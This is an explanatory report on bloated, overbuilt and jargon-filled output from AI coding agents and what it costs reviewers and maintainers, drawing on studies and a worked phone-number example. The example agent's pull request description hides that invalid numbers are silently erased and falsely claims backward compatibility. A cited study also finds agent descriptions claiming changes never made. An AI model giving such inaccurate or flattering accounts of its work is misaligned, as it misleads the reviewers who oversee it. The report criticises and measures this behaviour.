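# Verbose, jargon-heavy and overbuilt output from coding agents: what it costs in software review and maintenance

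## What counts as too much output, and where its costs fall

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands and delivers a finished change. Developers use agents to fix bugs, add features, write tests and update documentation. The agent often does what the developer asked but also adds more than they asked for, such as comments that restate the code, a very long description, a second copy of a function the project already had, or an extra layer of structure. Someone has to read all of this before it goes into the product, and whoever changes the program later has to deal with it again.

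Most of this excess is bloat or overbuilding. Bloat is code or text that a developer could remove without changing what the program does or losing information a later reader needs. Overbuilding means adding abstractions, options, checks or features that the task did not require. The two overlap, but an unrequested feature changes what the program does, so it can be overbuilding without being bloat.

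### From request to merged change

A coding agent usually starts from a prompt or from an issue, which is a written bug report or request for a change. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the agent run by GitHub, a code-hosting site, then works. The agent explores the code in a temporary computing environment and edits it on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. It can also run the project's tests and its linters, programs that check for style problems and common mistakes. If a developer assigned it an issue, the agent always opens a pull request and requests that developer's review when it finishes, according to GitHub's instructions. If the developer started from a prompt, the agent by default works on the branch without opening a pull request, and the developer can give it further directions before one exists.

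A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a codebase that others review before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a page where reviewers find the PR's written description and discussion, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Reviewers comment and the author revises, perhaps several times. A maintainer, a person responsible for the codebase, then decides whether to merge or close the PR. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that bots were already labelling, testing and reviewing pull requests before coding agents arrived, and a developer can now ask an AI reviewer to comment before reading the diff.

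In a book chapter on its own code review practice, Google says that ensuring later engineers can understand the code matters more than catching errors. Every change needs three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language checks that it follows the house style. One person often gives all three. Google treats about 200 lines as the upper limit for a small change.

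After the merge, other people and agents build on the code. Sometimes they revert it, which means undoing the merged change with a later one. Larger and older changes are harder to revert, because other code soon starts to depend on them. Churn generally means how much code developers change again after writing it, but studies measure it over different time windows and in different units, and some use the word for something else. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measures churn for pull requests that maintainers rejected, so there it can only mean the size of the proposed edit.

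*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) sorts earlier studies of coding agents by whether they look at the agent's first version, the review, the merge decision or what happened afterwards.

### A six-line request

Suppose a web shop has a sign-up page that stores phone numbers in a standard format and shows an error when a number is invalid. It does this with a small helper function:

```python
def normalize_phone(raw):
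    digits = re.sub(r"[^\d+]", "", raw)
    if not re.fullmatch(r"\+\d{8,15}", digits):
        raise ValueError(raw)
    return digits
```

The helper strips out spaces and punctuation, checks that a plus sign and 8 to 15 digits remain, and raises an error if they do not. A developer now asks an agent to make the profile page store numbers in the same format. Six changed lines are enough, five added and one removed:

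```diff
+from phones import normalize_phone

 def update_profile(user, form):
-    user.phone = form["phone"]
+    try:
+        user.phone = normalize_phone(form["phone"])
+    except ValueError:
+        return error("Enter a valid phone number")
     user.save()
```

The agent delivers this instead:

```diff
+import re
+
+class PhoneNumberService:
+    def __init__(self, fallback=""):
+        self.fallback = fallback
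+
+    def clean(self, raw):
+        try:
+            digits = re.sub(r"[^\d+]", "", raw)
+            if not re.fullmatch(r"\+\d{8,15}", digits):
+                raise ValueError(raw)
+            return digits
+        except Exception:
+            return self.fallback
+
 def update_profile(user, form):
-    user.phone = form["phone"]
+    # Clean the phone number and store it on the user
+    user.phone = PhoneNumberService().clean(form["phone"])
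     user.save()
```

That is fifteen changed lines, not counting blank lines. The pull request also has a 300-word description under four headings, which presents the change as a robust and extensible phone-handling layer. Both versions store a valid number correctly, so a test that tries only a valid number passes with either version.

Of the additions, the comment makes the least work. Nobody has to test it, but the reviewer and every later reader will read it, and anyone who changes the line below must also update the comment or leave it wrong. Google's guide for reviewers says comments are mostly for what the code cannot contain, such as the reasoning behind a decision. A useful comment here would have been "The text-message provider rejects numbers with spaces."

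The copied checking code is a clone, meaning code that repeats other code exactly or nearly. A reviewer who remembers the helper will spot the copy, but one who does not must work through the pattern of symbols from scratch. The helper's tests do not run the copy, so it needs its own tests, and whoever changes the phone rules later has to find and edit both places.

A later developer will find no good reason for the class and will wonder which other parts of the program pass in a different fallback value. None do, but someone ought to test that option because it exists. The fallback is a more serious problem. When a customer mistypes a number, the shop replaces the old number with an empty string and shows no error. Because the code catches every kind of exception, it also hides programming mistakes inside the function that would otherwise have caused crashes.

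The reviewer reads the description before the code, and it stays in the project's history for anyone who later wants to know why the profile page behaves as it does. The description omits what happens to an invalid number.

The example is invented, but *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes something close to it. Doernenburg, a software developer, added GitLab support to a Mac application, first with the Windsurf tool and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5. At one point the program would not compile because a function required an access token that should have been optional. Adding one question mark to the function's declaration would have fixed this. Windsurf instead substituted an empty string where the function was called, which gave the empty string a new meaning. An agent also proposed an unnecessary cache and rewrote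 logic for building web addresses that existing functions already handled. Doernenburg found the newer combination better, and calls the account an anecdote rather than a study.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) name five kinds of excess in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. In their scheme, the comment is excessive documentation, the copied check is verbose implementation, the class is overengineered, and the catch-all fallback is overly defensive. The fifth kind, scope creep, covers changes beyond the task, such as reformatting nearby code.

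### Three costs

Excess output first takes up **reviewers' time**, which the project loses even if the maintainer rejects the change. The undated essay *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, by a developer who reviews code for a project of over a million lines, says that review effort grows much faster than the size of the diff because a reviewer has to understand how the new code interacts with the rest of the system.

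People disagree about whether this cost will last. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents check every change and that people approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. If that works, a few hundred surplus words would hardly matter. According to the essay on maintainability, however, somebody still has to tell the reviewing agent exactly what the system should do. In the phone example, an AI reviewer could easily notice the copied code, but it could judge the empty string only if it knew that the shop wants an error message, which the request did not mention.

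Excess code also makes **later changes** harder. It reduces maintainability, which is how easily later developers or agents can understand, correct and extend code. *Yagni* ("You Aren't Gonna Need It", 2015), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that code for a feature nobody uses yet makes every other feature slower to build until someone removes it. The essay calls this the cost of carry and applies the same argument to small abstractions, which a developer can add in an hour without anyone planning for them.

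In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck published an argument, mostly written by an AI model at Beck's request, that extra code still matters when an agent can write it for almost nothing. On this view, typing was never the main expense, because structure built early commits the project to a guess, and the project pays for it before getting any return. Agents also have to read code, which weakens the claim that tidy code matters less when they do the later work. A second phone checker is one more thing for them to find and understand, or to miss. How much this slows them down has to be measured by experiment.

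**Defects and tangled structure that appear after months** are the hardest to trace. Suppose the shop decides to accept numbers that begin with 00 instead of a plus sign. A developer updates the helper, and the sign-up page works, but the profile page still runs the old copy, so it treats these numbers as invalid and silently erases them. The clone and the fallback did little harm on their own, and the tests passed at the merge. By now other parts of the program may use the class, which makes it harder to remove, and the person who approved the change may have moved to another team.

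Spending less time on review can mean more work later. A reviewer who approves the fifteen lines after a quick look saves time that day but leaves the problem to someone else. Asking for the six-line version takes longer, and the extra time is recorded as a slow review.

### When extra lines are worth having

The six-line version would be better with a test, even though that would make it longer. According to Google's chapter, a change in behaviour should come with revised tests, and a careful reviewer would ask for one that submits an invalid number and checks that the old number is kept. Three of the six lines are there only to show the customer an error message when the number is invalid. Removing them would shorten the diff, but an invalid number would then crash the page.

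So a raw line count is a poor measure of bloat. Wang and colleagues instead compute a "bloat ratio", the length of an agent's patch in characters divided by the length of the human patch for the same task. They exclude changes to tests, non-Python files, and all newly added files. This keeps an agent from scoring badly for writing tests, but if the agent had put `PhoneNumberService` in its own file, most of the excess would not have been counted. The human patch is also an imperfect baseline for the right length, because people sometimes leave out checks they should have written.

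*Yagni* makes a similar distinction. It exempts tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) because they make later change easier, and it allows preparing for the future where that adds no complexity. It also acknowledges that building something early is occasionally cheaper. A reviewer often cannot know whether that will be true of the code under review, so some judgments of overbuilding are forecasts.

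### Four kinds of evidence

A static metric is a number computed from the text of the code without running it, such as length, duplication or complexity. The best-known complexity metric is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each branch adds 1. Static metrics are repeatable, take little compute and are easy to apply to thousands of changes. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, uses them to track the decline in code quality over many rounds.

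These metrics are only indirect measures of review and maintenance effort, and none of them records how long anyone spent reading the code. The phone example shows how they can mislead. If exception handlers count as branches, `update_profile` scores 2 in the short version and 1 in the agent's version, because the agent moved the branches into the class. Someone who looked only at that function would conclude that the agent's code was simpler. A clone detector that ignores matches shorter than six lines would miss the copied check.

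Tests mostly check what the code does, not how it is built, so they do not fill the gap. In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), an agent extends an addition function to more and more types of number. The agent can paste in a new copy for each type and pass every test, because the tests check only the sums. The benchmark therefore checks separately that the types share one implementation.

Reviewers can judge things that metrics leave out, such as whether an abstraction suits the project. Maintainers' merge decisions carry particular weight, because maintainers have to work with the code after it is merged. But reviewers disagree, a confident description may sway them, and during review they can only predict how much work the code will create later.

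Controlled experiments directly measure how code affects later work. Researchers hold the task fixed, vary the code, and record how long the work takes or whether it succeeds. If only the code differs, any difference in the outcome must come from the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gives agents the same tasks in minimal pairs, which are matched versions of code that differ in how clean they are. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) links pull requests in chains of two to study what happens when later work builds on earlier code. The tasks in such experiments are usually short and few, so the experiments mostly can't measure slow decay over a year.

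Field comparisons look at real projects over longer periods. Comparing teams that use agents with teams that do not proves little, since the two may have differed all along. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among adopters of a tool with the change among non-adopters. If reverts rise from 4 to 7 per hundred merged changes among adopters, and from 4 to 5 among non-adopters over the same months, the estimate is (7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 extra reverts per hundred. The estimate holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. It fails if, for example, teams adopted agents just as they began a rushed rewrite. Even a sound estimate gives the effect of adopting the tool as a whole, and cannot separate the effect of surplus code from that of producing more changes.

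Stol and Fitzgerald explain in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research* that no single design settles such questions, because a study cannot maximise precise control, realistic conditions and wide applicability at once. Field studies of agents also have a newer problem with incomplete review records. Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that some developers now review changes inside their conversations with an agent, which leaves no comments on a pull request. A study that relies on those comments would count a carefully reviewed change as unreviewed.

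## Comments, descriptions and jargon

A comment is text in a source file that the computer ignores when it runs the program. People write comments for whoever reads the code next, which may now be an agent. In the phone example, the agent's comment only restated the line below it, while the more useful one gave a reason: the text-message provider rejects numbers with spaces.

Comments go stale when someone changes the code and leaves the comment alone. Suppose the short version of the phone change had carried the agent's comment, and the shop now decides that customers must confirm a new number by text message before it replaces the old one. A developer changes `user.phone` to `user.pending_phone`, so that the number goes into a waiting field:

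```python
# Clean the phone number and store it on the user
user.pending_phone = normalize_phone(form["phone"])
```

The comment is now misleading because the customer's stored number doesn't change. Python runs the file without a warning and the tests pass, since neither checks comments. Someone who later searches for the code that updates the shop's phone numbers may believe the comment and build on the wrong line.

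The comment about the provider would still be true after this change. Almost any edit can make a comment that restates the code false, while a comment that gives a reason usually stays true for longer. It can still become outdated if, for example, the shop moves to a provider that accepts spaces. Nobody would be editing that line then, so nobody would think to delete the comment.

Agents sometimes write comments about the edit itself, such as "now uses the new phone service". Wang and colleagues count this as excessive documentation. Such a comment makes sense only to someone who remembers the old code, and the project's history already records what changed.

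### Stale comments and bugs

Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, looked for a link between stale comments and bugs in eight Java projects from Apache. They traced bug fixes back to the commits (saved sets of changes) that introduced the bugs, and sampled a similar number of other commits. For each function that changed in the week before a sampled commit, they used GPT-3.5 to check whether the comment above the function still matched the code.

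Bug-introducing commits accounted for 60% of the cases with a mismatched comment and 50% of those with a matching comment. Both rates are higher than in everyday development because the researchers deliberately sampled many bug-introducing commits. The odds ratio is about 1.5, although other counts in the same paper give 1.4. Over two weeks the ratio fell to 1.14. It also ranged widely across projects, from 0.72, where mismatched comments went with fewer bugs, to 2.68.

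The researchers conclude that a stale comment does most of its harm soon after it goes stale. But a rushed week could produce the same pattern, because hurried developers forget to update comments and also make more mistakes. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't cover comments written by coding agents.

Radmanesh and colleagues also describe more direct evidence from Tan and colleagues, who found 62 bug reports about outdated or confusing comments in FreeBSD, an operating system. In four other codebases, including Linux and Mozilla, Tan's group checked a narrow class of comments against the code and found 60 contradictions. In 33 of them, the comment was right and the code was wrong. A comment can therefore expose a bug if its writer knew what the code was supposed to do. When an agent's comment only restates the code it wrote, the comment usually repeats any mistake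 in that code.

False comments can also mislead AI models. In one case from *CodeCrash* (2025), researchers added false comments to a short function and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for its output. The model worked through the code correctly, but then accepted a false comment that a key step had no effect. This is a single case with deliberately false comments, and newer models may do better.

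### Whether comments help readers

If comments reliably helped people understand code, a few unnecessary ones might be worth putting up with. The experiments give mixed results.

In *Commenting Source Code*, Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues asked 277 people, 227 of them professional developers, to use, extend or repair short pieces of Java code. Some participants saw code without comments, some saw comments on individual lines, and others saw comments that described whole functions. One of the paper's examples of a line comment, "add current roman numeral to result", restates the line of code directly below it.

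Comments had almost no effect on how often people solved the tasks or how long they took. Only 66 people finished the study, so some comparisons rest on few answers. The researchers also reviewed ten earlier experiments. Three showed a clear benefit from comments and two showed none. The other five showed a benefit that was marginal or depended on the circumstances, for example one for students but not for professionals.

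In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested commenting closer to the heavy kind that people complain about in agents' code. They put a comment on nearly every line of 12 short Java programs and tracked the eye movements of 20 students who had to work out what each program would print. With comments, a combined score for speed and correctness fell by 30% on one program and rose by 34% on another. Up to 23% of the points where the students' eyes rested were on comments. The researchers wrote the comments carefully and disguised obvious function and variable names, so the comments could add more than they would in clearly named code.

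The students rated the comments as helpful even though their scores did not consistently improve. Börstler and Paech (2016), in *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, found something similar with 104 students. Changing the comments affected how readable the students found the code, but not how well they understood it. This may not hold generally, because FORRT's register of replications lists a 2024 repeat of the experiment that did find a difference in understanding.

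Comments also affect whether people use code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript puzzle alone and then showed them an AI-written solution with or without comments. Programmers who saw comments adopted more of the AI's code, regardless of their experience. The comments may have made the code more persuasive without making it clearer, which would be a reason for reviewers to be careful, or they may have helped people see that the solution was good. Li and colleagues measured how similar the final code was to the AI's solution, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

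The main known drawback of redundant comments for agents is extra reading. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* reports a test of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on clean and messy versions of the same projects. In one project, the clean version had 8,205 more comment lines than the messy version, and Claude Code read 1.2% more text when it worked on the clean version. After the researchers removed redundant comments, such as section banners and paraphrases of the next line, the gap was 223 lines and Claude Code read 18.0% less text on the clean version than on the messy one. In a second project, where the gap had been 1,281 lines, the difference in text read went from 1.3% more to 8.5% less. The difference barely changed in two projects whose versions had similar numbers of comments from the start.

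Part of this saving came from the files being shorter. After an adjustment for file length, the advantage in the first project was 13.0%. The researchers treat the size of the effect with caution because they ran each task only five times per version, they made many of the edits by hand, and runs of the same task vary widely. The run that uses the most text typically uses about two and a half times as much as the run that uses the least.

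### How many comments agents write

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after the merge, measured the share of added lines that were comments in each of 8,933 pull requests. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and contain Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code.

| Author | Pull requests checked for comments | Median lines changed, all pull requests | Median comment share of added lines |
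|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 241 | 495 | .076 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,102 | 76 | .065 |
| Cursor | 571 | 96 | .042 |
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 63 | 0 |
| Devin | 1,224 | 61 | 0 |
| Humans | 1,225 | 52 | 0 |

At a share of .076, a change that adds 500 lines has 38 lines of comments. The median of zero for Codex, Devin and humans means that at least half of each group's pull requests added no comment lines. Size may account for some of the differences, because both people and agents tend to comment long or complex code. A 52-line change often needs no comment, and Claude Code's typical pull request was almost ten times as long. All five agents now run on newer models, which may write more or fewer comments.

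These shares measure the quantity of comments, not their usefulness. The comment about the text-message provider and the comment about cleaning and storing each count as one line. A low share could mean that the author left out useless comments, or that nobody recorded why the code works as it does.

Other comparisons disagree about whether AI tools write more comments than people. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports a higher share of comments in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. In a study of 250 files from 144 tasks, Atlassian (2025) found no significant difference in comment quality between human code and code from its own agent, RovoDev, which then ran on GPT-4. The study's only listed measure of comments is their share of the code, so this result is also about quantity.

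Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness. They took agents' bug fixes that passed the tests but were longer than the human fix, and had two AI models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the reasons for the extra length. The models chose excessive documentation for about 20–30% of these fixes, less often than wordy code (about 60%) or changes beyond the task (50–65%). The researchers told the models to treat the human fix as ideal, so the models could have marked a helpful comment as excess just because the human had not written one.

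### The length and style of descriptions

Agents also write pull request descriptions. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, complains that these usually summarise every change. They are "complete, but very long", and a reviewer needs a lot of time just to find out what the pull request is about.

Bakker, who works on Java platforms, would rather see one sentence on what changed and why, along with any question the author wants advice on. For example, an author who flips a setting's default could explain why this should be safe and ask whether anyone sees how it might fail. This is one developer's experience, so it can't show how common such descriptions are.

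*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents that Kraishan studied. It measured the length of each description in characters and the number of headings, list items, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases per 1,000 characters. It also examined how people responded, using 28,961 reviewer comments that were neither empty nor written by bots.

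| Agent | Typical description | Share merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, with polite phrases | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

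Copilot's pull requests drew the most comments, most of them neutral. Claude Code's drew the longest comments and the largest share of positive ones, while Cursor's drew the largest share of negative ones. Reviewers responded faster to pull requests from agents that wrote more structured descriptions, and finished with them sooner.

The study does not establish that headings and lists get changes merged, because the five agents it compares also differ in their users, their tasks and the quality of their code. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the changes with structured descriptions may have been easier or better.

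Half of Codex's finished pull requests were open for about a minute or less, which left little time to read a description on GitHub. Many of those developers probably either looked at the work in Codex before the pull request existed or never looked at it closely. Comparing long and short descriptions by the same agent, for similar changes, would give a much better idea of the effect of style.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

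A reviewer who relies on the description can also go wrong because it is inaccurate. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 pull requests for this problem. They drew them from the same public collection that Watanabe and Kraishan used, so the three studies largely cover the same pull requests. Their formula combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

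match = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

The scope score measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The files score measures whether the kinds of file mentioned in the description, such as tests, were changed. The task score measures whether the language suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted any total below 0.61 as a serious mismatch. Suppose an agent's description mentions new tests, but the agent changed no test files. If the files score is 0 and the other two are perfect, contributing 0.3 each, the total is 0.6, which counts as a serious mismatch.

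By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch, but the true number could well be different. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the formula detected only 55% of the mismatches they found. About a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false positives. The formula would probably miss the fault in the phone example, where the description covers the right file and task but leaves out what happens to an invalid number.

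In 45.4% of the 432 pull requests whose descriptions fully or partially mismatched the code, the agent described changes that it never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Maintainers merged eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the merge rates calculated from the paper's figures are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the Copilot pull requests may have contained no finished work.

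Changes with a serious mismatch between description and code were still less likely to be merged, and waited longer, after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But an agent that describes its work wrongly may also have done the work badly, in which case a maintainer would have rejected the code whatever the description.

Most agents' descriptions fit their code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared descriptions with diffs and found consistently close agreement in meaning. This suggests that the descriptions are accurate, but one that merely went through the diff file by file would also agree closely with it, and the reviewer would learn little from reading it.

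Gong and colleagues also advise reviewers to be suspicious when a description seems too brief for the amount of code. Bakker's single sentence would fail that check on a large change, even if it covered everything that mattered. The two pieces of advice conflict because both use length as a guide. The reviewer needs an account of how the program's behaviour changes, which might take one sentence or several paragraphs.

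### Jargon and generic phrasing

Jargon is a separate problem from length, and technical terms can save words. Many reviewers will know that an "idempotent" operation has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Jargon is a problem when a term sounds exact but hides what the code does. Generic phrasing, such as "follows best practices", is a third problem because it would suit almost any change.

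The agent's description in the phone example might begin like this:

> This PR introduces a robust, extensible phone-handling layer that significantly enhances data integrity across the user profile domain. By leveraging a dedicated service abstraction, it encapsulates normalization logic in a single cohesive component, ensuring seamless and consistent processing of contact information. The implementation follows established best practices, including defensive error handling and configurable fallback semantics, to gracefully accommodate a wide range of input scenarios. These improvements lay a solid foundation for future scalability while maintaining full backward compatibility with existing workflows.

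In plain words, the change is this:

> The profile page now stores phone numbers in the same format as the sign-up page. If a number is invalid, the page replaces the old number with an empty string and shows no error. A new class, `PhoneNumberService`, duplicates the checks in `normalize_phone`.

The agent's paragraph has 81 words and the plain version has 46. The plain version leaves out eight words that only praise the change or add emphasis: robust, extensible, significantly, cohesive, seamless, consistent, gracefully and solid. It also drops four claims, about data integrity, best practices, future scalability and backward compatibility. The claims about data integrity and backward compatibility are false, because the old code kept whatever the customer typed and the new code discards an invalid number.

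In the plain version, 19 of the 46 words explain what happens to an invalid number, which the agent's paragraph calls only "configurable fallback semantics". A reviewer who read the plain version would probably object at once, and would also ask why the agent had copied the checks instead of calling the existing function. If the agent's paragraph were cut to the nine words "Adds a robust phone-handling layer with configurable fallback semantics", the reviewer still would not know that the shop will lose phone numbers.

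There seems to be no experiment on whether wording alone slows or misleads reviewers. Researchers would have to give reviewers the same code and the same facts, in plain words for some and in jargon for others, and record how long each review took and which faults the reviewers found. Watanabe and colleagues counted polite phrases, but not jargon or vague claims. Gong and colleagues put generic text in the same group as incomplete descriptions, so readers can't use their figures to tell bad wording from missing information.

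The nearest thing to evidence is one task in the experiment by Nielebock and colleagues, which professionals solved less often when the code had line comments than when it had none. The comments explained "prefix" and "suffix", but the two text variables held the input and the output, and the researchers suspect that this confused people. They had also given the variables uninformative names, which would have made the comments harder to connect to the code. This was the only one of nine tasks in which comments significantly changed how often professionals were right, so the result may be due to chance.

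## Duplicated code and missed reuse

Unlike a surplus comment, a second copy of a function runs, so it can affect what the program does. In the phone example, a developer updated the helper but missed the agent's copy, so the profile page erased valid numbers.

Finding a copy can be hard, because a clone need not match the original exactly. Its author may have renamed the variables or changed a few lines. The hardest clones to find do the same job with different code. The agent could have written the phone check like this:

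```python
def clean_number(text):
    kept = "".join(c for c in text if c == "+" or c.isdecimal())
    if kept[:1] == "+" and kept[1:].isdecimal() and 9 <= len(kept) <= 16:
        return kept
    raise ValueError(text)
```

This function accepts and rejects the same numbers as `normalize_phone`, but the two share almost no text. Neither a developer searching the project for the original's pattern of symbols nor a clone detector that compares lines would find the second version.

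### How copies drift apart

*Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) looked for faults caused by copied code in five programs already in use. Three were C# programs at the reinsurer Munich Re, one was a 17-year-old Cobol program at a life insurer, and one was Sysiphus, an open-source Java tool. The researchers searched with a detector for stretches of at least ten statements (twenty in Cobol) that matched apart from a few edits. They then showed each program's developers the copies that differed and asked whether the difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

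The detector found 1,427 groups of clones, and in 724 of them the copies differed. Developers judged 203 of these groups to differ by accident, and 107 of the 203 to contain a fault. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data. Forty-four caused wrong behaviour that users could see, and 46 caused problems they would not see, such as small memory leaks.

One of the crash faults was in Sysiphus, which had two copies of a function that turned a set of items into a list of links. Someone had added a check for a missing set to only one copy, so the other could still crash.

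The count of 107 is conservative. When developers could not tell whether a difference was deliberate or harmful, the researchers recorded it as deliberate and harmless, and the Cobol developers assessed only 68 of their 151 groups. The researchers' claim that the differing lines contained more faults than ordinary code is weaker, because they had no fault counts for the rest of these programs. They instead compared their results with a published range of 0.1 to 50 faults per thousand lines, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

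Most of the differences between copies were deliberate. Developers often copy code as a starting point for something that needs to work differently, and in that case a change to one copy should not be made to the other. Accidental differences accounted for 10% of the groups of copies that differed in the Cobol program, compared with 29% to 37% in the other four programs. The Cobol program's maintainers copied code so often that they routinely searched for duplicates when they made a change, which probably explains part of the gap.

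Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, used faults that a German engineering firm had recorded in its own bug tracker, because a fault that developers confirm when a researcher points to it may never have bothered anyone. In three Java systems at the firm, 17% of the clones that differed from each other had contained a recorded fault. The developers had changed most of these clones together, and for half of the faults they had applied the fix to every copy.

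Wagner and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and concluded that clones that differ do not seem more prone to faults than other code. In one study of four open-source projects, most reported bugs were unrelated to clones.

The harm seems to depend heavily on whether developers know the copies exist. Someone who copies a function by hand knows where the original is, at least for a while. If an agent writes its own version without finding the original, possibly nobody knows both exist. The older studies don't cover that situation, so their fault rates may be too low for code written by agents.

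### A benchmark for reuse

Counting clones, as SlopCodeBench does for part of its verbosity score, measures how much code repeats but not whether the agent had seen the original. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark designed to measure both. The benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks, called turns, set in five established Python libraries, including the charting library seaborn. The code an agent writes in one turn stays in the project, so in later turns the agent can reuse its own functions as well as the library's.

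An automatic process creates each turn in four steps:

1. A program maps which functions in the library call which others.
2. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, follows the links in this map and picks a few functions that could belong to one task. From turn 2 onward it starts from the previous turn's functions, so that the new task builds on them.
3. The same model writes a description of the task, a reference solution that calls the chosen functions, and a set of test inputs. The process runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs.
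4. Automatic checks confirm that the reference solution passes the tests, that an empty solution fails them, and that the reference solution really does call the chosen functions.

The reuse targets for each turn are the existing functions that the reference solution calls. A turn has an average of 1.9 targets from the library and, from turn 2 onward, 2.4 from earlier turns. The task description never names the library targets, so the agent has to find them. It does list the functions that the agent wrote in earlier turns, with their inputs and outputs, and encourages the agent to reuse them.

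Each turn begins a new session in which the agent remembers nothing of the previous ones. The agent has to put its code in a new file and leave the existing files alone. Ma and colleagues then calculate three measures:

recall = targets the agent read this turn ÷ all targets this turn

reuse rate = targets the agent's new code calls ÷ all targets this turn

duplicated-chain rate = chains with at least one reimplementation so far ÷ all chains

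They calculate recall and reuse separately for library functions and for the agent's own functions. They count a function as read if the agent opens even one line of its body. They count a target as reimplemented if the new code does not call the target but does call at least 80% of the functions the target calls. The 80% excludes Python's built-in functions, and the rule applies only to targets that call at least three other functions.

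Suppose, for example, that the web shop's code is the library and a chain has reached turn 3. The task is to send a text message to customers whose orders are late, and the reference solution calls four existing functions:

| Target | Who wrote it | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `normalize_phone` | The shop | Yes | Yes |
| `late_orders` | The shop | No | No |
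| `late_message` | The agent, turn 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `send_in_batches` | The agent, turn 2 | Yes | No |

Recall is 1/2 for the shop's functions and 2/2 for the agent's own. The reuse rate is 1/2 for each group. The agent never found `late_orders`. It read `send_in_batches` but still wrote its own code for sending messages.

Suppose `send_in_batches` calls five other functions and the agent's new code calls four of them. That 80% overlap makes the new code a reimplementation, so the chain counts as duplicated from turn 3 onward. If 29 other chains already contain a reimplementation, the duplicated-chain rate at turn 3 is 30 of the 75 chains, or 40%.

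The measure misses small clones. If `late_orders` calls only two other functions, the agent's replacement for it cannot count as a reimplementation, however similar it is. The copied phone check would not count either, because `normalize_phone` calls only two functions that are not built into Python. The measure can also count code that calls the same helpers for a different purpose.

### What the agents read and reused

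Ma and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. They ran each one in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which makes eight combinations and 3,000 turns. These are the averages across the eight, with the row on library functions reused calculated from the paper's figures:

| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
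| Library functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a reimplementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The agents read much less of the relevant library code in later turns, but they reused it almost as often. Ma and colleagues think the agents repeated calls to library functions that they saw in their own earlier code, without looking up the functions. This saves reading, but the agents may miss details that matter for the new task.

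When agents failed to reuse their own functions, it was rarely because they had not found them. In every combination, they read at least 98.9% of the earlier functions they were supposed to build on, but they wrote something else instead more often as the chain went on.

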